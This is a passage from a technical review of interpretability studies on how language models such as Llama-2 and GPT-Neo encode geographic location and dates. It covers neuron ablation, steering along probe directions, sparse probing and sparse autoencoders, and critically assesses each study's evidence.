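A larger ablation had almost no measurable effect. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B guide an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid within ten steps. At each step, the model read a description of the grid and answered "UP", "DOWN", "LEFT" or "RIGHT". The descriptions came in six formats, including explicit coordinates, a grid drawn with symbols, and prose.

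Martorell looked for units whose activation predicted whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal. The same 286 units did so in all six formats, compared with 12 when the units' numbering was shuffled between formats. Most lay in layers 12 to 22. The 286 units were also slightly more active on unrelated questions about the positions of objects than on non-spatial questions, so they seemed good candidates for representing space in general.

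With all 286 units silenced, the model still succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 59% when intact. When the units that tracked the agent's position in every format were silenced, it succeeded in 62%. Martorell concluded that these abstract units are a minor part of a widely distributed system, and that units specific to one format are enough for the task.

The experiment is too small to support a firm conclusion. With 100 trials in each condition, a difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 10. In an earlier run with the same format, the intact model succeeded in 66% of trials, which differs from 59% by more than the supposed effect of the ablation. The position units had only 50 trials.

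The units also differ from Llama-2's space neurons. Martorell counts 4,096 per layer, which is the length of the vector that each layer outputs, so they appear to be single entries of that vector rather than feed-forward neurons. If the model stores position along directions that involve thousands of entries, removing a few per layer leaves most of the signal in place. The ablation trials also used the format that states the coordinates of the agent and the goal, so the model could choose its move by comparing two pairs of numbers, without using a map learned in training.

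Martorell also silenced every unit that predicted correct moves in this format, which was 59.7% of all units, and the model could no longer write a coherent answer. Ablation is therefore hard to interpret at both extremes. Removing a few units may leave enough copies of the information for the model to use, and removing most of them destroys abilities unrelated to space.

### Moving an activation along a probe's gradient

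Editing a direction avoids part of this problem because it changes many entries at once by small amounts. Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's first preprint, *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such edits change what a model does. It used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, and cities from 100 countries. Each name included the city's district, as in "London, Ontario".

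They trained some of their probes to minimise the distance on a sphere instead of the squared error in degrees. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, whose latitudes differ by Δφ and longitudes by Δλ, the distance is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

where r is the Earth's radius. This measure treats 180° east and 180° west as the same line, which removes the fault that Ernest Davis had found in the original probe. It also accounts for the shrinking of a degree of longitude towards the poles, from about 111 km at the equator to half that at 60° north. On GPT-Neo, the resulting map separated the countries more clearly than the map from squared error, on which China and Japan overlapped.

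Chen and colleagues found that nonlinear probes consistently outperformed linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo, and that adding layers to the probe helped, up to about three. Gurnee and Tegmark had found almost no such advantage in Llama-2. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Chen and colleagues used other models and averaged activations over all tokens of a prompt instead of taking the last token of the name. But the near tie in Llama-2 may not extend to other models and methods.

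To edit an activation h, Chen and colleagues repeatedly took a small step against the gradient of the probe's error:

h_new = h − ∂L/∂h

where L is the distance between the probe's prediction and the city's true location. Each step brings the encoded location closer to the truth. Reversing the sign moves it further away.

In their first test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they improved the encoded location in an earlier layer, fell when they worsened it and stayed the same when they added random noise. They also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

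The researchers trained the classifier themselves, so its results are only weak evidence about the model's behavior. They show that the edit can still be read at the last layer, but not that it affects what the model predicts. The second test therefore used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and continued "is located in the country of". The researchers edited the activation of the city name's last token at layer 12, with 80 steps in each direction.

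| Edit to the encoded location | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Change in the score of the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.012 |
| Further from the truth | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues took this as evidence of a causal link. They suggested that the improvement was tiny because the model was already performing close to its best.

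### Why the asymmetry weakens the inference

The fall of 0.4959 brought accuracy almost to zero, so the unedited model must have named the right country for about half of the cities. Correcting the encoded location repaired only about one in 280 of the wrong answers, far fewer than expected if location errors had caused many of them. Some of the other errors may have had nothing to do with location. The researchers counted only the first token of the country's name as correct, so "the" before "United States" would have been wrong. Even so, the gain is too small to be good evidence that the model uses the encoded coordinates to name the country, although repeating the edit 100 times showed that the gain was statistically reliable.

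Another explanation for the large fall is that steps towards the true location get smaller as the error shrinks, while steps away from it get larger. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the error by a constant factor, say 0.95 in one direction and 1.05 in the other. After 80 steps, an initial error of 10° has shrunk to 0.2° or grown to almost 500°. Distance on the sphere can't exceed half the Earth's circumference, but an activation that starts near the right place can still move much further away from it than towards it.

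Such a large edit can push the activation outside the model's normal range, which may disrupt predictions of every kind. Attributing the drop in accuracy to location would require showing that an equally large edit in a random direction leaves accuracy intact, or that the original edit doesn't affect predictions unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues report neither control for next-word prediction. Stronger evidence would be a model that answers "Argentina" after an edit that moves Tokyo to Buenos Aires, but they report this kind of edit only for the classifier, whose answer stayed the same.

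Even the sensible shift in Tokyo's scores could occur in a model that stores no coordinates. The earlier model had only three features, one each for Kenya, Italy and Norway, and its latitude probe had the weights −1, 42 and 64. Palermo has the features 0, 1 and 0, so the probe outputs 42°. To raise the output to Norway's 64°, a gradient edit changes the features in proportion to the probe's weights, to about 0, 1.16 and 0.24. The Norway feature rises more than the Italy feature, but the Italy feature is still much larger. This resembles the result for Tokyo, although the model contains only country labels. Editing along a probe direction changes whatever the probe combined, so the edit can't show whether that was a coordinate or a set of countries.

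### Directions from partial least squares

The best-known steering experiment on Llama-2 is in Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They took 1,000 popular people or places for each of several quantities, including birth year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the model's numeric answer and the activation of the last token of each name at 30% of the model's depth.

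Instead of principal components, which ignore the answers, Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary together with them. Let X be the table of activations and y the list of answers, both with their averages subtracted. The first direction is

w₁ = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

so each of its entries is proportional to the covariance between one entry of the activation and the answer. The method then removes from X everything that the position along this direction predicts and finds the next direction in what is left. A weighted sum of the positions along the first few directions predicts the answer.

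The first direction of partial least squares is a better choice for steering than an ordinary probe's weights. In the earlier example of a residual stream with the entries latitude + 3t and t, the best probe for latitude has the weights (1, −3). If latitude and t are uncorrelated, the first direction of partial least squares is (1, 0), which is the direction the activation moves when latitude changes and t stays fixed.

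In Llama-2-13B, seven of the directions predicted the model's answers about birth year with an R² of 0.91, and two to six were enough to reach 95% of the best score for each quantity. Predictions from principal components needed 50 to 100 components. The scores compare predictions with the model's answers, not with the true values, so the model's factual errors don't lower them.

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the directions affect the output by editing the model's activations for 100 people or places that they had not used for fitting. They varied the edit in 80 steps over the range of values found in the training data. They applied each edit over five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can compensate for a single small edit.

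### Predicting Popper's birth year and changing it

Without edits, Llama-2-13B correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. The table shows its answers after edits of different sizes along two of the directions, or components.

| Edit | Component 1 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
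| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Component 1 predicts birth years best, but component 5 changes the model's answer for Popper's birth year more smoothly. Pushing down along component 1 takes the answer to 1619 and then back up to 1888. Component 5 gives an almost perfectly ordered sequence, and component 4 comes close, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The paper's opening example, in which the model gives Popper's birth year as 1929, 1957 and 1968, matches component 5.

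This may be the study's most important detail for the debate over Llama-2's map. A direction can predict birth year because it reflects a person's profession, nationality or style of name, which all vary with the period. Later layers might not use any of these to produce a year, so the direction with the best probe score may not be the one the model uses. One person is weak evidence, and the best of six components will look smooth partly because it was selected, but the averages for each quantity show the same mismatch between prediction and steering. Elevation was by far the hardest quantity to predict in Llama-2-13B, with an R² of 0.43, but one of the easiest to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the edit and the answer. Longitude had an R² of 0.79 and a rank correlation of only 0.55.

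The average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population. The comparison slightly favors birth year, because the researchers chose which layer and tokens to edit by testing what worked best for birth years in Llama-2-7B, then used the same settings for everything else. Longitude might do better with settings chosen for it.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the answers are plausible. Edits along the population component changed the answer for Zittau, a German town, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The unedited answer was 40,000. The first step up gave 10 million, and larger steps gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and of the Earth. The model jumped between numbers that are common in text rather than moving the town along an accurate scale.

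### Side effects on unrelated quantities

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether a direction represents only one quantity by editing along it and asking the model about another. If a direction represented only birth year, for example, editing along it should not change the model's answer about a town's population.

| Model | Average effect on the intended quantity | Average effect on other quantities |
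|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, an edit moved unrelated answers almost as consistently as the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may have a general direction for small and large numbers, which later layers convert into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The 13B model may also have more specific directions. Its mean of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population if the mean covers all nine quantities, because the other seven would need to be close to perfect.

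Some side effects are reasonable because the quantities are related. Editing birth years changed death years with a correlation of 0.68, and a person born 50 years later should also die later. Towns at high elevations tend to be small, so editing elevation or population could also change the other. But such links can't explain why the average effect on other quantities was so close to the intended effect in the 7B model.

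If an edit also makes the model prefer larger numbers in general, a later birth year after steering is not evidence that the model represents a timeline. A useful control would be to ask the edited model a question about time whose answer contains no number, such as whether a person lived before the French Revolution.

### Comparing two people or two places

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Einstein was born before Newton. A general push towards larger numbers can't directly produce a yes or no. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, shifted the second name's activation along the first partial least squares component and counted how often the answer changed. As a control, they shifted the activation in a random direction.

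For birth and death years, altering the fitted direction changed the answers clearly more often than altering the random one. The effect occurred only in about the first half of the layers, much as in Modell's experiment. This is better evidence that the model uses the encoded year in further reasoning than the shifts in Popper's birth year were.

However, this measure counts every changed answer, whether or not the change makes sense. Moving Newton's birth to a later date should only change the answer to the question about Einstein from "no" to "yes". If confused answers in both directions made up much of the total, the edit would be disturbing the comparison without controlling it. Counting the two directions separately would test the claim much more strictly.

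For latitude, the fitted direction did little better than a random one. The models also had trouble comparing latitudes. With the best wording, Llama-3-8B gave the correct latitude, to the nearest degree, for 72% of places. El-Shangiti and colleagues built the comparisons from places whose latitude it had answered correctly, but the model identified the more northerly of two places only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 76% on the corresponding comparisons of birth years.

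This is close to the test Davis proposed using the distance between two cities. His doubt was largely justified for this model when it gave a single direct answer to these prompts. It could state both latitudes but could not reliably compare them. A model that writes out its steps could state both latitudes before comparing them, but it would be using its own text rather than a position in its activations.

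### Steering the relations between objects

The same method can apply to positions described in a prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B identified the relation with near-perfect accuracy, which is unsurprising because the sentence states the relation.

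They reduced the six probe directions to three dimensions and added the resulting vectors to the activation of the final token, just before the model answered a question about where the object was. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended word.

| Intended relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
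| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues concluded that the model uses this spatial representation in generation, and suggested that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several words. That does not explain why steering almost always failed for "behind", which is one word. The geometry may explain it better. In a space with three axes, "in front" and "behind" should point in opposite directions, but in the model's full activation space at layer 24, the two probe directions are almost at right angles (84°). They become opposites only after the reduction to three dimensions, so a vector built from the reduced space may have little to do with how the model represents "behind".

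A successful edit is also ambiguous because the method is output-centric. Adding a vector at the final token, just before the answer, may only raise the probability of the word "above" without changing where the model represents the cup. Tehenan and colleagues report no random-direction control and no test of whether other answers change to match. If the model used a spatial layout, it should also answer after the edit that the table is below the cup. Editing the tokens for the cup early in the network instead would let researchers ask several such questions about the same altered scene.

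### Evidence of use from neurons and from directions

Changing Llama-2's space and time neurons alters its output, so they play some role in the model, but that role remains unclear. Ablating them affects predictions about Europe, tropical climates and the pop music of one period, which suggests that they represent regions and periods at least as much as coordinates. Pinning one neuron can alter a decade digit, but this doesn't show that the model needs that neuron to date a work.

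Editing along probe directions changes the output more, and in a more orderly way, than altering single neurons. These changes support the claim that Llama-2 uses information about dates that a linear method can find, at least when a prompt asks for a date. It is less certain what each edit changes inside the model, because an edit along a fitted direction moves every feature that varies with the target. The side effects in Llama-2-7B show that these features can include a general preference for larger numbers. The evidence is weaker for places than for dates on every available measure. Longitude was hard to steer, edits to latitude barely beat random ones, and improving GPT-Neo's encoded locations hardly improved its answers.

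Most of these prompts also require the model to state the quantity that the edit changes. A model could store a birth year solely to state it when asked. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested a less direct use, the choice of verb tense, with prompts such as "In 1950, there". But the researchers had trained the year directions to change the tense, and the prompts already contained the year.

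No published experiment appears to have done the equivalent for places that a model knows only by name. Such an experiment could shift the activation of "Palermo" towards the latitude of Trieste, then ask the model about January temperatures, the distance to Tunis and which of two cities is further north. Palermo and Trieste are both in Italy, so country labels could not explain correct changes in the answers. The edit also could not produce those changes by making one word or number more likely, because the three answers have none in common.

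## Small groups of neurons and learned features compared with full probes

A probe limited to 3, 30 or 300 neurons would fall between a single neuron, such as L19.3610, and a probe on the whole residual stream. Its accuracy would show how widely the model spreads a quantity across neurons. For Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark reported results for single neurons and full probes, but not for small groups of neurons. Their probes on principal components also had few weights, but each component mixes thousands of entries of the residual stream.

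### How weak neurons add up

Suppose each of 100 neurons has the activation

a = s + e

where s is latitude, scaled to a variance of 1, and e is noise with a variance of 9. The noise is unrelated to latitude and to the noise in the other neurons. One neuron then has a correlation with latitude of 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. If a probe averages k of these neurons, s stays the same but the variance of the noise falls to 9/k, so the correlation rises to

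1 / √(1 + 9/k)

| Neurons averaged | Correlation with latitude | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The last R² is about as high as the probe's R² on world places in Llama-2-70B, although no single neuron in the example follows latitude closely. A probe can therefore do well when every neuron is weak, so a failure to find good space neurons would not have counted against the probe's result. Ablating one of the 100 neurons would also reveal almost nothing here, because R² would fall only from 0.9174 to 0.9167.

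The example depends on the noise being independent across neurons. If all the neurons shared a tenth of their noise variance, the average of 100 would have a correlation of only 0.71 with latitude, and adding more neurons could not raise it above 0.73. A fitted probe could do better than an average if some other neuron carried the shared noise but not latitude, because the probe could subtract that noise.

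L19.3610 is much stronger than the neurons in the example. The projection onto its weights correlates at 0.77 with release dates and so explains about 59% of their variance. Three equally good projections with independent errors would together reach an R² of about 0.81, slightly more than the full probe's 0.788. A linear probe could combine them the same way, so Llama-2-7B probably has at most about two time neurons of this quality with independent errors.

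### Choosing k neurons

A few months before the work on space and time, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing to study small groups of neurons. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that gives nonzero weights to at most k neurons. Its inputs are the neurons' activations after their nonlinear function, not the entries of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons plausible units of meaning. The residual stream could be rotated, and the surrounding matrices adjusted to match, without changing what the model computes, so there is little reason to expect a feature to be concentrated in a few of its entries.

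The difficulty is deciding which neurons to use. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, from which one can form more than 10²⁷ groups of eight. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron separately by

average activation with the feature − average activation without it

and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Another ranks neurons by their weights in a probe fitted to many neurons at once. A variant of this drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refits the probe and repeats until k are left. There is also an exact search for the best group, but Gurnee and colleagues had to restrict it to 50 candidates and one minute per search, and it often ran out of time. After the selection, they fitted a new probe on the chosen neurons alone.

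They applied these methods to seven Pythia models and more than 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word is a verb. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The averages below use the best layer for each model and feature.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
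|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights in a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

A probe on one well-chosen neuron achieves most of the performance of a probe on eight well-chosen neurons. A probe on eight random neurons comes fairly close to the single-neuron probe, so information about a typical feature is also present in many neurons that a selection method would not choose. Selecting neurons by their individual scores works as well as any other method when k, the number of neurons, is 1. It works slightly less well than the best alternative when k = 8, probably because the eight highest-scoring neurons contain overlapping information.

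### One neuron, three or a thousand

Individual features differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the middle layers, some neurons appeared to respond almost only to French text or to code in one programming language. In the smallest model, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

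Detecting the phrase "social security" required three neurons from the same layer. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, in some cases more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so they act like the independent noise in the example above.

A probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, where its accuracy was 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

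It is uncertain where latitude would fall in this range. All the features in the study were binary, and the paper expresses doubt that its findings transfer to continuous ones. A threshold can remove a little interference from a binary feature, but the same interference would shift an estimate of latitude by a few degrees. The selection methods extend easily to continuous targets, so one could plot accuracy against k for latitude in Llama-2.

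Such a plot would still need interpreting. If five neurons identify athletes much better than one does, the model may have spread a single "athlete" feature over all five, or it may have a separate neuron for each of five sports. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular sports. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two cases, because if each neuron represents a different sport, only one should be active for each athlete. The same check would help distinguish neurons that each label a region from neurons that jointly encode latitude.

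### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

All these methods choose neurons by how well they predict a feature, but a model may not depend on the neurons that predict best. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Ablating them one at a time barely changed the model's answers about those facts. Other neurons may have carried the same information, or the model may have worked out the fact earlier.

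Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared the two kinds of ranking directly. The models had to copy an internet address or a domain name from a record in the prompt, a task that involves neither geography nor dates. They also use "neuron" differently, to mean one entry in the output of an attention head.

The causal ranking is based on how far the probability of the correct answer fell when they set each neuron to zero. The correlational ranking is based on how much each neuron's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary question. They then built a detector from the top neuron in the causal ranking. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

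| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | the same | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. This is a strict test, because small chance differences can decide the order when several neurons carry nearly the same signal. The rankings also measure slightly different things, one concerning the copied answer and the other the type of prompt. Even so, choosing the neuron with the highest correlation would usually have missed the most important one. Similarly, among Heinzerling and Inui's directions for birth year, the best predictor was not the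 most effective for steering.

The last column, which shows results on records from a different source, may matter more for the space and time neurons. Detectors that used whole heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971 on those records, but three of the single neurons did worse than chance, including one that had been perfect on the original data. The correlation for L19.3610 was measured on one list of songs, films and books, so testing it on a list compiled in another way would be a useful check.

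### Features learned without coordinates

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace the model's neurons with a longer list of learned features. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x from the residual stream and computes

z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zD

Training adjusts W and D so that x̂ comes close to x while most entries of z are zero:

‖x − zD‖² + λ · (penalty on active features)

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching row of D is its direction in the residual stream. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, z might have 32,768 entries, of which about 64 are active at once.

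A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input x:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and ŷ = W_dec·f + b_dec

An autoencoder therefore describes what an activation contains, and a transcoder describes what a layer computes from it.

Neither method uses latitudes or dates in training, so neither is biased towards what the probe had learned, as the search for space neurons was. But the sparsity penalty introduces a different bias, towards features that are active for few inputs. A feature for latitude would have to be active for nearly every place name, so training may instead produce several features that each cover one region.

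### Transcoder features for periods

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* traced which features in Gemma 2 2B influence answers to questions that mention a year. It found 31 general numeral features that were involved regardless of the year, and about 40 features specific to each year from 2020 to 2024.

The features closest to a timeline are in layer 14. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 name people, places and events associated with particular years, and recorded which features responded to them. Several features were active for overlapping ranges of years, which together covered 2015 to 2024. They were inactive for subjects with no particular period. This result is closer to the original work on Llama-2 than most later studies of dates are, because the inputs were names rather than numerals. But it covers only ten years, and at least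 one of the features seems to concern the stock market and economic indicators, so its period may come from the news of the time.

To test whether the model needs the 31 general features, the researchers pushed the features' activations to negative values. The F1 score for questions about 2020 fell from 0.91 to 0.38, compared with a fall to 0.74 when they did the same to 31 random features. The model also became more likely to give its answer for the present than its answer for the stated year, which did not happen with the random features. This is good evidence that the general features help the model use a written year. But they respond to numerals, so the ablation doesn't show how the model dates a song or a person.

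Adding a year was harder than removing one. The researchers amplified the features specific to a year while the model answered a question that did not state the year. Depending on the year, this closed 18% to 59% of the F1 gap between that question and the same question with the year written out. They suggest the edit was too crude because it changed nearly every token and left the original wording about the present in place.

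### Ablating spatial features

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, did a similar experiment on space using abstract puzzles instead of real places. In the orientation task, the model reads a starting direction and a series of turns, then chooses the final direction from four options. In spatial program execution, it follows instructions such as "Move right by 2 units" from the point (0, 0, 0) and chooses the final position.

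The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the puzzles and ablated the features most involved in the spatial answers. Accuracy fell by 29% on orientation and by 14.5% on program execution, while ablating non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

The larger figure, a drop of 29%, is less convincing. The Qwen2.5-7B models got only 23 to 28% of the orientation questions right, and guessing gives 25%. The drop must therefore be relative, from at most 28% to no more than about 20%. Losing information about direction should reduce accuracy to 25%, so a lower score suggests that the ablation disrupted the choice among the four answer letters. Linear probes also failed to predict the direction from any layer, with an R² of about zero.

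The result for program execution is more credible, because the models answered about half of these questions correctly and a probe recovered the final position with an R² of around 0.4. But the task is mostly arithmetic on coordinates, and An and colleagues found that many of the errors were purely arithmetical. The ablated features may therefore have been part of the model's arithmetic.

They also report that only 12 to 18% of the features were shared between tasks, and conclude that the models have no common representation of space. Overlap between learned features is an unreliable measure of this, since two autoencoders can divide the same information into different features.

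### Cutting a curve into pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked what a sparse autoencoder does with a quantity that the model represents along a curve or surface. They distinguish three outcomes:

- capture, in which a small fixed group of features is active for every value and together spans the whole curve;
- shattering, in which each feature covers its own stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere;
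- dilution, in which many features with overlapping stretches share the work.

All three can reproduce the activations accurately. In capture, one reads the value from how strongly the same few features are active, while in shattering, one reads it from which feature is active.

They trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each quantity, such as temperature, age or the year, they selected features one at a time and measured how much of that quantity's curve the selected features reproduced together. Adding features kept improving the reproduction well past the small number that would be enough if the autoencoder had captured the curve. They concluded that current autoencoders dilute these quantities across many features.

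With the prompt "The date is" followed by a year, most autoencoders learned some features that respond to the year's last digit, and so become active once every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. A last-digit feature is useful for reading "1987" but could hardly help to place Dante in time. The study also describes geography as a hierarchical tree. Its prompts state a latitude and longitude and then ask for the country, so the tree isn't evidence about whether the model associates the name of a place with nested regions.

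Bhalla and colleagues found that features belonging to the same quantity need not point in similar directions. Grouping features by cosine similarity failed to bring together those for colours, for days or for temperatures. Grouping them by which ones are active together, or exclude each other, worked much better. A search for features that resemble a latitude probe could therefore miss most of the features that make up a map. Individual features also differed between autoencoders, but the overall arrangement of a quantity's values was much the same in all of them.

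### The mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested sparse autoencoders as a way to test their conjecture of a mesh of reference points at several scales. A mesh with one scale and one dimension is enough to show how this would work. Suppose the model has three features with reference points at 20°, 40° and 60° north. Each feature is 1 at its own latitude and falls in a straight line to 0 at the next point. For Milan, at about 45°, the features are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and a probe with the weights 20, 40 and 60 gives

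0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45

The probe gives the exact latitude of every place between 20° and 60°, although none of the three features is latitude itself. Points spaced a degree or two apart would represent the details that distinguish neighbouring towns.

A mesh of reference points accounts for much of the evidence on Llama-2. It explains why probes did much better on a missing country than on a missing continent, since a probe can learn a reference point's weight from neighbouring places. A neuron that reads one reference point would respond to a region, as L20.7423 seems to respond to Europe. A mesh differs from country labels because its features change gradually, inside countries as well as across borders. Borders seem to matter in Llama-2, so some of the reference points may be countries.

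The best space neuron could track location less closely in a larger model, even if the model's map is better, because the mesh is expected to grow with model size. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar process in which a larger model replaces one neuron for capital letters with several neurons, each for a different reason to capitalize. If neurons for regions split in the same way, each would cover a smaller area and correlate less with latitude.

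The overlapping features for periods in Gemma 2 2B look like a mesh for time, and the decade features in Llama-3.1-8B look like its coarser level. But sparse training also tends to produce such features from a smooth curve, so they do not show that the model itself uses reference points. Sparse training may also explain the apparent levels, because an autoencoder with more features can divide the same curve into smaller pieces. None of these studies trained an autoencoder on the places, people and works that Gurnee and Tegmark used.

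Examining the activations directly would be better than using an autoencoder, whose pieces might be mistaken for the model's own. If the model represents a place as a mixture of its nearest reference points, the activations for places between two reference points should lie along a straight line, with a corner at each reference point. If the activations lie on a smooth surface instead, they should curve throughout, without corners. One could test this on the average activations of places in narrow bands of latitude.
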